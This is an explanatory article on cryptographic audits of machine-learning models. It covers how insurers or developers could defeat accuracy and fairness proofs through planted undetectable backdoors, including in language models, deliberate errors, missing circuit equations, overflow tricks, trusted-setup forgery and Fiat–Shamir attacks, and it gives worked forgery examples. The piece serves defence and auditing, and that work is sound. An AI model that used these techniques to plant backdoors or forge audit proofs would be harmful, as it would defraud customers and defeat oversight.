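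The accuracy figure remains true because measured and true accuracy depend only on a model's answers, not on its size. Gong and colleagues stress that they found no flaw in the soundness of the proofs, which do not cover how much computation a model uses.

The trick saves time only when the provider answers a query, because the proof still takes as much work as the declared model requires. In the experiment, proving took 4.8 times as long as it did for the small model, and about as long as it did for the honest large model. An insurer that proves every decision would therefore save very little time.

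Model size matters when prices or rules depend on the number of parameters. Gong and colleagues quote glossaries from Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, and CoinGecko, a publisher of cryptocurrency data, that describe zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning as covering model size. Gong and colleagues also consider extra proofs that the weights are not trivial, but these take more computation and a provider may find a way around them. Secure hardware could confirm which computation ran, but customers would have to trust the manufacturer and the hardware's resistance to attacks.

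### Deliberate errors on rare inputs

An insurer whose model has a true accuracy of 99% can wrongly decide 10,000 out of a million claims a year, and it can choose which ones. If the largest 1% of claims are all valid and make up 20% of payouts, denying them would cut payouts by a fifth. The insurer could instead deny every valid claim from one small town.

A larger test set doesn't prevent this, because the errors are within the permitted 1%. Suppose the model wrongly denies the claims of 100 particular people, who each file one of the million claims. A random test set of 10,000 claims has a 63% chance of including at least one of theirs, but each one lowers the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

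*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. A tax authority buys a model that recognises fraudulent returns with 90% accuracy. The developer has built two secret lists into the model, one of people it always clears and one of people it usually flags.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is more flexible than a list because it lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that buys a model for loan decisions. The developer could charge applicants for advice on which digits of the requested amount to change to get the loan approved.

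In their definition, a backdoored model $\tilde h$ comes with a key $k$ and an algorithm that turns any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ with the opposite answer:

$$x'=\mathrm{Activate}(x;k),\qquad \tilde h(x')\neq\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained model. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for those that can read the model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* proves that backdoors of both kinds exist under standard cryptographic assumptions.

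The black-box construction can add a hidden check to any model. The check reacts only to inputs with a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. No efficient algorithm without the key can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that they differ on a random claim. Anyone who drew $1/\gamma$ claims would have a good chance of finding a difference, so $\gamma$ must be negligible. Since the two accuracies differ by at most $\gamma$, no accuracy audit of practical size can distinguish the models.

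The white-box constructions cover two specific training methods. In both, the developer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an auditor who could read the whole model would miss the backdoor, and a proof of training would help only if it also showed that the random numbers were genuine. The 2022 paper suggests that the verifier could supply these numbers. This works if the developer contributes only computing power, but not if it also chooses the data and the method, as an insurer normally does. The paper also shows that some backdoors survive further training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to obfuscated neural networks and language models.

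An insurer that wants to cheat its own customers can use a secret list instead of a backdoor. The greater risk is that an outside developer or an employee sells the key to a backdoor to people who file fraudulent claims. The insurer could then pass an audit honestly and still be defrauded through its certified model.

#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense* shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as washing one's hands removes germs that nobody can see. The method goes back to work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and asks for

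$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

This takes three calls to $P$, each on a randomised input. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most 45%, so a majority vote over many choices of $u$ almost always gives the right sum. An attacker who corrupted $P$ on one particular pair $(x,y)$ would gain nothing, because the user never queries $P$ on that pair directly.

The same approach works for machine learning if the correct labels have enough structure. For yes-or-no labels, the paper covers functions such as shallow decision trees and rules that depend on a few features. For numerical labels, it covers functions that are close to linear or polynomial. The corrected answers are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The method only queries the model, so the weights can stay secret. An insurer could commit to the corrected version and have it audited.

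Correct insurance decisions may not have this structure, and the paper shows that no method can work for every population. An older defence, randomised smoothing, adds noise to the input and combines the model's answers for several nearby points. A developer who targets one customer can defeat this defence by corrupting the answers on all the points near that customer's claim, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. The newer methods avoid this problem by querying random points from the whole population, where an accurate model is mostly right.

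### Changes in the population

The guarantee that Luck and colleagues prove for commit-sample-prove covers the population from which the auditor drew the test claims. Suppose a model is right on 98% of ordinary claims and 68% of flood claims. If floods account for 10% of claims, its accuracy is 95%. If a wet year raises that share to 40%, its accuracy falls to 86%, although the commitment and the proof are still valid.

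If $w'_g$ is the new share of group $g$ and $\mathrm{acc}_g$ the model's accuracy in that group, the new accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(h)=\sum_g w'_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g(h)$$

as long as nothing changes within the groups. An auditor that certifies a separate figure for each group lets customers recalculate the total when the mix changes. This requires enough test claims in every group and reveals a little more about the model.

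The auditor can monitor the mix of claims without knowing the correct decisions, but it is harder to notice when the correct decisions change. If a court rules that standard policies must cover a certain kind of damage, the claims look the same, but many denials that used to be right are now wrong.

An insurer may also foresee or cause a change in the claims it receives. It could schedule the audit before the storm season, or start selling flood insurance after the audit. A certificate should therefore state the types of claim and the period it covers, and it should expire.

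### Checks on customers' queries

OATH, the fairness audit by Franzese and colleagues, keeps up with such changes by drawing its data from the customers. It first certifies a committed model. Then, whenever a customer submits a query, the customer and the company sign their messages to each other, and the customer sends the auditor a hash of the query and the answer. This exchange takes about a quarter of a second and requires no zero-knowledge proof. Later, the company proves to the auditor that its recorded answers treat two groups of customers similarly. For a random sample of these answers, it also proves that the certified model produced them and that the records match the customers' hashes.

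Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which cheating changes the measured gap between the groups' approval rates, and $\nu$ the number of records the auditor checks in each group. To change the gap by $\varepsilon$, the company has to falsify at least a share $\varepsilon/2$ of one group's records. It is therefore caught with a probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

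With 3,800 checks per group, a company that shifts the gap by one percentage point escapes detection with a probability of at most $5.3\times10^{-9}$. In one place, the paper gives this figure for 1,000 checks per group, but the formula gives 0.7% for 1,000 checks. In the logistic regression experiments, an audit with 7,600 checks took about 83 to 85 minutes. The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the number of customers.

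These checks protect groups better than individuals. If the groups are equally large, a company that falsifies ten answers among a million has about a 93% chance of escaping detection in 7,600 checks. But the company has signed its answers, so a customer who doubts one could demand a prediction proof for it.

OATH assumes that the company, the auditor and the customers don't collude, and that nobody invents customers. A company with enough fake customers could submit queries that make its approval rates look equal. If the auditor told the company in advance which answers it would check, the company could use the certified model only for those. Franzese and colleagues consider collusion between companies and regulators unlikely because of the legal penalties, and they leave verifying customers' identities to other mechanisms.

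FairProof instead certifies each customer's result separately. Write $x_{\mathrm{rest}}$ for all of a customer's features except sensitive ones such as race. The certificate for a customer $x^*$ states a distance $\varepsilon$ such that

$$\|x_{\mathrm{rest}}-x^*_{\mathrm{rest}}\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \implies\ h(x)=h(x^*)$$

People whose other features are similar enough get the same decision, whatever their race. The company proves that it calculated $\varepsilon$ correctly from the committed model. To save computation, it may report a distance smaller than the true one, which understates the model's fairness.

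On a credit dataset, Yadav and colleagues needed 1.17 minutes on average to produce a 43.5-kilobyte certificate. Franzese and colleagues measured almost four minutes per customer for a network with only 130 parameters. The certificate doesn't show that the decision is correct. For example, a model that denies every claim would satisfy the condition for any distance, because it treats all customers alike.

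### Correct labels that arrive late or never

OATH can compare approval rates as soon as the company has answered, because it needs only the decisions and the customers' groups. *FairZK* (2025) derives bounds on fairness from a model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without using individual records. It took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. Measuring accuracy, like some fairness measures such as equalised odds, also requires the correct decisions, which are in neither the model's parameters nor the customers' queries.

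OATH's records and random checks would also work for auditing accuracy. The customers' hashes fix the claims and answers now, and experts can label a random sample months later. To change the measured accuracy by one percentage point, the insurer would have to falsify at least 1% of the answers. The probability that 1,000 random checks would all miss the falsified answers is at most about 0.004%.

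Such an audit would follow the commit-sample-prove order, because the insurer committed to the model before the customers filed their claims. It would also detect changes in the population, though only after the delay for labelling. The experts should not see the model's decisions, because these might influence their own.

The sample has to be random, and appeals are a poor substitute. Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 claims and wrongly denies 500, but only 100 of those customers appeal. All 100 win, and the insurer reports an error rate of 1% when the real one is 5%. Customers whose claims it wrongly approved have no reason to appeal.

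Some correct labels never arrive. A bank that rejects a loan application doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid. If a share $u$ of the cases has no label and the model is right on a share $a$ of the others, its accuracy could be anywhere between

$$(1-u)\,a\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-u)\,a+u$$

With 40% of the labels missing and 95% accuracy on the rest, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. The bank could narrow this range by approving a small random share of the applicants its model rejects and waiting to see who repays, but it would lose money on those who don't.

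## Faults in the proof system and its code

An insurer can prove a false accuracy figure without a clever model if the software that checks its proof contains a mistake. The tiny soundness errors in research papers apply only if the system's equations, parameters and code are all correct. One missing equation can raise the insurer's chance of success from $10^{-37}$ to 100%.

*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) divides systems that use short non-interactive proofs into four layers. The circuit is the list of equations that the prover's values must satisfy. The frontend is the compiler that turns a programmer's code into these equations. The backend is the proof system, including the verifier. The integration layer is the software around it, which in an audit would include the program that gives the verifier the commitment, the test set and the pass mark.

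### Missing equations

In the accuracy proofs described earlier, two equations tie each match bit $b_i$ to the difference $d_i$ between answer and label, using a helper value $v_i$ from the prover:

$$b_i = 1 - d_i v_i, \qquad d_i b_i = 0$$

If the programmer forgets the second constraint, the insurer can set every $v_i$ to 0, which makes every $b_i$ equal to 1 and gives any model a score of 100%. The commitment still contains a valid model and the proof still computes every prediction correctly, but the count of correct predictions is false.

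Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this gap, because it only helps a prover who changes the proving software. The standard software computes the right helper values, including the match bits, so true accuracy figures pass and false ones fail.

### The linear regression case

Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found and fixed a missing check of this kind. In the thesis, a company proves to an auditor that it trained a model correctly on committed data. One of the models is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. For record $i$ with features $x_{i,j}$ and label $y_i$, the error is the prediction minus the label:

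$$e_i = \sum_j w_j x_{i,j} - y_i$$

Training adjusts each weight $w_j$ in proportion to its gradient,

$$g_j = \sum_i s_i\, e_i\, x_{i,j}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for the records used in the current training step and 0 for all others.

The verifier checked that the gradients followed from the list of errors the company had committed to, but not that these errors were consistent with the labels. For example, three records might have a single feature with values 1, 2 and 3 and labels of 2, 4 and 6. With a weight of 1, the errors are −1, −2 and −3 and the gradient is −14, so training should increase the weight. If the company commits to three zeros instead, the gradient is zero. The weight stays at 1, and the model appears to fit the data perfectly.

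Sharma's system proves training steps and doesn't report an accuracy figure, but a proof of a regression model's accuracy could use the same list to calculate the mean squared error. In this example, the error is 14/3. Without a link to the labels, an insurer could prove that the error is zero.

The corrected verifier compares the two sides of the error equation at a random point $r$:

$$\tilde e(r) = \sum_j w_j \tilde X_j(r) - \tilde y(r)$$

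The tildes mark polynomials that encode the lists of errors, features and labels. If even one error value is incorrect, the two sides are different polynomials. For $n$ records and arithmetic modulo $p$, the two sides then agree at a random point with probability at most $\log_2(n)/p$. This bound is about $2^{-252}$ for 256 records, the largest number in Sharma's experiments. With 23 features, the check accounts for 25 of the 142 commitment openings that the auditor verifies in each training step.

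The auditor's algorithm in the thesis still appears to lack two other checks. The company hides its data by adding random numbers to the terms of each gradient sum, but the algorithm doesn't check that these numbers add up to zero. If they added up to 5, the gradient would shift by 5. The algorithm also doesn't check that each $s_i$ is 0 or 1. Sharma mentions neither condition in the soundness argument. The auditor could easily check the first with one more opening for each list of random numbers, at the point where every coordinate is one half, because the polynomial's value there is the average of the list.

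### Overflow and range checks

Circuits calculate modulo a prime, so numbers that reach the prime wrap around to zero. In the toy model used earlier to explain prediction proofs, the insurer approves a claim if its score is at least 20, with arithmetic modulo 97. To compare a score with 20, a circuit typically has the prover write the score in binary. Seven binary digits can represent any number up to 127, so the prover can write a score of 3 as either 3 or 100, since both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. If the prover writes 100, a claim that should be denied is approved.

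Every score from 0 to 19 has a second form like this. A model that gives every claim a score of 3 could reach 100% accuracy in the audit, because the insurer can pick the form that matches each label. The insurer has the same freedom as the owner of a malformed decision tree, even though it committed to a valid model. To prevent this, the circuit must require the binary number to be below 97.

Accuracy thresholds also depend on range checks. To prove at least 950 correct answers out of 1,000, the prover can show that the number of correct answers minus 950 lies between 0 and 50. With 600 correct answers, the difference is −350, which wraps around to an enormous number and fails the check.

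A range check usually splits a number into small pieces, limits the size of each piece, and verifies that the pieces add up to the number. Code4rena (2025), a platform for security reviews, reported that a range check in code from the company Succinct left out the last step. A dishonest prover could supply any pieces of the right size, so the check did not restrict the number. The function that computed the pieces rejected numbers that were too large, but only the prover runs that function. Another function in the same file included the missing step. In an accuracy audit, this mistake would let a model with 60% accuracy pass a 95% threshold.

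### Trusted setup

Sharma's system needs a trusted setup for its KZG commitments, a common way to commit to polynomials. The public parameters contain powers of a secret number $\tau$ in a form that hides them but still allows limited calculations. A commitment to a polynomial $f$ is the value $f(\tau)$ in this hidden form. To prove that $f(z) = y$, the prover supplies a hidden number $q$, and the verifier checks that

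$$q\,(\tau - z) = f(\tau) - y$$

If $y$ is correct, $f(X) - y$ is divisible by $X - z$, and the prover can use the public parameters to evaluate the quotient polynomial at $\tau$. If $y$ is false, the quotient is not a polynomial, and producing $q$ should be infeasible without knowing $\tau$.

For example, let $f(X) = 2X + 3$ and $\tau = 10$, so that $f(\tau) = 23$. The true value at $z = 4$ is 11, and $q = (23-11)/(10-4) = 2$. Someone who knows $\tau$ can also forge a proof that the value is 5 by using $q = (23-5)/(10-4) = 3$.

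An insurer that knows the secret could therefore prove any accuracy figure for any commitment, and the forgery might be undetectable. In Groth16, a widely used system with very short proofs, the simulator used to prove zero knowledge is an algorithm that uses the setup's secrets to produce fake proofs with exactly the same distribution as real ones.

The usual precaution is a ceremony in which many people contribute randomness, so that the secret stays unknown as long as at least one of them deletes their part. Sharma recommends such a ceremony for real use, but the prototype generates its parameters from fixed text strings, so anyone with the code could recompute the secret. This doesn't matter in a speed test, but it would make an audit worthless.

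Transparent proof systems have no such secret, though their proofs generally take longer to verify. To get a short final proof, some projects use Groth16 to prove that they have verified a transparent proof. Chaliasos and colleagues point out that the final proof then depends on a trusted setup again.

### Hashes in place of random questions

Non-interactive proofs rely on the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986. It replaces the auditor's random challenges with the outputs of a hash function $H$. If $x$ is the public statement and $m_1,\ldots,m_k$ are the prover's messages so far, the next challenge is

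$$r_k = H(x, m_1, \ldots, m_k)$$

Changing the statement or a message changes the challenge unpredictably, so the prover can't tailor its messages to a challenge it already knows.

This protection fails if the programmer leaves something out of the hash. Suppose the verifier's last check is $A + r a = B$, where $a$ is the claimed number of correct answers and the prover's messages determine $A$ and $B$. If the hash doesn't cover $a$, the prover can compute $r$ first and then solve for $a$. Trail of Bits, a security company, disclosed flaws of this type in 2022 and named them "Frozen Heart". The flaws affected several implementations of proof systems, including PlonK and Bulletproofs, and let attackers forge proofs of random statements.

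A random statement is of little use to an insurer if the random part is the accuracy figure, since nobody would believe a claim of $10^{70}$ correct answers out of 1,000, but a random model commitment would look normal. If an auditor records the commitment, the test set and the pass mark before the proof begins, the insurer can't adjust any part of the statement. This doesn't help, however, if the hash leaves out one of the prover's own messages. zkSecurity, another security company, describes such a flaw in a proof program of the Solana blockchain.

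### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir

Security proofs for Fiat–Shamir usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function whose outputs are independent random numbers. A real hash function is a short program that the prover can read and run. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) explains that a scheme proven secure in such an idealised model can still be insecure in practice. Until 2025, researchers had shown such failures only in protocols they had designed to fail.

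In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov describe an attack on non-interactive versions of GKR, a standard layer-by-layer protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. For any hash function, they construct a circuit for which a prover can produce an accepted proof of a false output. The circuit contains a copy of the hash function, so it can compute the verifier's challenge in advance and adjust its values to match.

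They also show that for every circuit there is another one that computes the same function but lets the prover "prove" an output of its choice. An auditor therefore can't recognise a dangerous circuit by testing its outputs.

The result matters for neural networks because zkCNN, the proof system for image classifiers, is based on GKR. Sharma describes another GKR-based system, Kaizen, which proves the training of neural networks. *ZKML* (Cho, 2025) notes that EZKL, the toolkit South and colleagues used for their attestations, uses a different proof system, Halo2. Halo2 also relies on Fiat–Shamir, but the 2025 attack does not apply to it directly.

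Even with GKR, the published attack doesn't work on an ordinary image classifier, because the classifier's circuit consists of sums, products and simple activation functions and doesn't compute a hash. The attack is a greater concern if the insurer supplies its own circuit, which an auditor can prevent by generating the circuit from a public architecture. Kaizen needs more care because it combines the proofs of many training steps by verifying earlier proofs inside a circuit, which normally means computing the hash there. This meets one of the attack's requirements but doesn't make an attack possible on its own.

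In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. This seems right when the auditor controls the circuit, but an insurer that writes its own would have a reason to make it vulnerable to the attack.

One fix is to use a hash function too complex for the permitted circuits to compute. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2025), Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed a more general fix, which adds a specially designed proof of work to the calculation of each challenge. They proved that it blocks the known type of attack in an idealised model, but not that it is secure with every real hash function. An auditor can also avoid the problem by running the interactive version, though customers then depend on the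 auditor's signature.

### How common the faults are

Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024, mostly from security reviews of blockchain projects. Of these, 124 could let a prover convince a verifier of something false:

| Layer | Vulnerabilities | Of which break soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 94 |
| Backend | 23 | 17 |
| Integration | 13 | 11 |
| Frontend | 6 | 2 |

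Missing or weak equations caused 95 of the 99 circuit vulnerabilities. The most common root causes were mistakes in translating a program's logic into equations (34 cases) and failure to restrict inputs (25). Only three of the 141 vulnerabilities threatened the secrecy of the prover's data, so such faults may well be more likely to make an auditor's conclusion wrong than to expose an insurer's model.

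These figures don't measure the share of deployed systems that are faulty. Reviewers often find mistakes before a system is deployed, and many of the reports don't demonstrate a working attack. Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on such a system, but this is weak evidence of safety because a forged proof can be hard to recognise.

Recent reviews show that the problem persists. Veridise's *Ziren zkVM* (2025) lists 23 issues in a system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly. Some concerned only maintenance or unnecessary equations, but others could have helped a dishonest prover. The pseudonymous reviewer n0zom1z0 reported severe flaws in the April 2026 code of Jolt, a system with the same purpose. Verifiers can also be faulty. Least Authority's *Linea zkEVM (crypto-beta-v1) Security Audit Report* (2024) describes one that accepted any permutation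 query, which is a check that two lists contain the same values in a different order.

The closest parallel to a false accuracy figure comes from quantum computing. Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about the performance of its quantum circuits for breaking cryptography. Trail of Bits exploited mistakes in Google's proof code to forge a proof of better performance than Google's. An insurer could forge a proof of a false accuracy figure in the same way if the scoring program contained such mistakes.

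There is less public evidence about faults in machine learning libraries. EZKL's *Security* page warns that missing constraints can let the verifier accept a bad proof. It also says that a compiler such as EZKL should eventually be less prone to this than circuits written by hand, but that the software is still under development. A mistake in a compiler can affect the circuits for many models, and correcting it can repair them.

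### Formal verification

Reviewers can use software to search for missing equations. Write $C(x,y,w)$ if the circuit's equations hold for input $x$, output $y$ and helper values $w$. In this notation, $x$ includes the committed weights. The circuit is deterministic if

$$C(x,y,w) \text{ and } C(x,y',w') \implies y=y'$$

This property means that the same input can't have two provable outputs. It rules out the free match bits and the score that counts as either 3 or 100. According to Veridise's *Find out why ZKM chose us for crypto security*, the company used its tool Picus to verify this property in Ziren's circuits. Veridise (2026) also offers Picus in a service that runs checks whenever developers change their code.

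A deterministic circuit can still be wrong. If a programmer accidentally counts every denial as a correct answer, each model has exactly one provable score, but it isn't the model's accuracy. Excluding such mistakes takes a stronger property:

$$C(x,y,w) \implies y=h(x)$$

where $h$ is the function that the circuit should compute. zkSecurity developed Clean, a language for writing circuits together with proofs of their correctness, which the proof checker Lean then verifies. Someone still has to define $h$ correctly. For an accuracy proof, the definition has to include the commitment, the labels, the count and the pass mark.

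In 2024, Azucena Garvía Bosshard, Jonathan Bootle and Christoph Sprenger published a machine-checked proof that the sumcheck protocol, which zkCNN depends on, is sound. The proof covers the abstract protocol but not zkCNN's code. A full guarantee for an accuracy figure would need machine-checked proofs for the circuit, the protocol and the verifier program, and for the way they fit together. The examples here each cover only part of this.

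### Independent review

Human reviewers can find mistakes at every layer, including the specification. Three Veridise analysts spent five weeks reviewing Ziren. Trail of Bits' *A deep dive into Axiom’s Halo2 circuits* (2025) reports several soundness flaws that could have broken the security of Axiom, a system built on the same framework as EZKL.

Trail of Bits also reviewed EZKL itself in March 2025, with 11 weeks of effort (*Zkonduit EZKL*, 2025). According to Zkonduit, the company behind EZKL, the review covered version 21.0.0. It therefore gives no direct assurance about later changes to the code, or about the attestations that South and colleagues produced in 2024. An audit certificate should name the exact version of the proof software, so that customers can learn of any flaw later found in it.

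AI has made reviews easier to repeat. zkSecurity used language models to search CIRCL, a cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare, and reported seven vulnerabilities, including one that allowed a forged proof. Cloudflare has fixed all seven. In most of the important projects zkSecurity examined, its specialised AI tool found everything that general language models had found, as well as more serious mistakes. Dishonest provers can use similar tools, so an auditor should repeat the search as models improve. A review that finds nothing doesn't prove the code is correct.

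### A second proof system

An auditor can also require proofs from two independently built systems. An insurer that reports a false figure then has to find a flaw in both. If each system has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that the insurer can exploit, the chance that both do is 0.25%. In practice the chance will be higher, up to 5%, because the two systems may share a library, a hash function or a mistaken specification.

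Some blockchain software already supports several proof systems. Least Authority's *Ethrex* (2026) describes a program for Ethereum that works with four different provers (SP1, RISC0, OpenVM and ZisK) and with secure hardware. Supporting several systems adds security only if the verifier requires more than one of them to agree. For an accuracy audit, a second proof also adds proving time, and someone must specify the same model in both systems.

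The two proofs must also refer to the same model. Otherwise, an insurer that can forge proofs in one system could commit to a bad model in that system and a good one in the other. It would pass both accuracy checks, then answer customers with the bad model and prove those answers in the faulty system. Customers can prevent this by demanding a prediction proof from both systems for every decision, because the insurer can't prove a wrong answer in the sound system if the good model gives the right one. Sharma's thesis has a similar gap, because it commits to the training data once by column and once by row, and only assumes that both commitments contain the same data.
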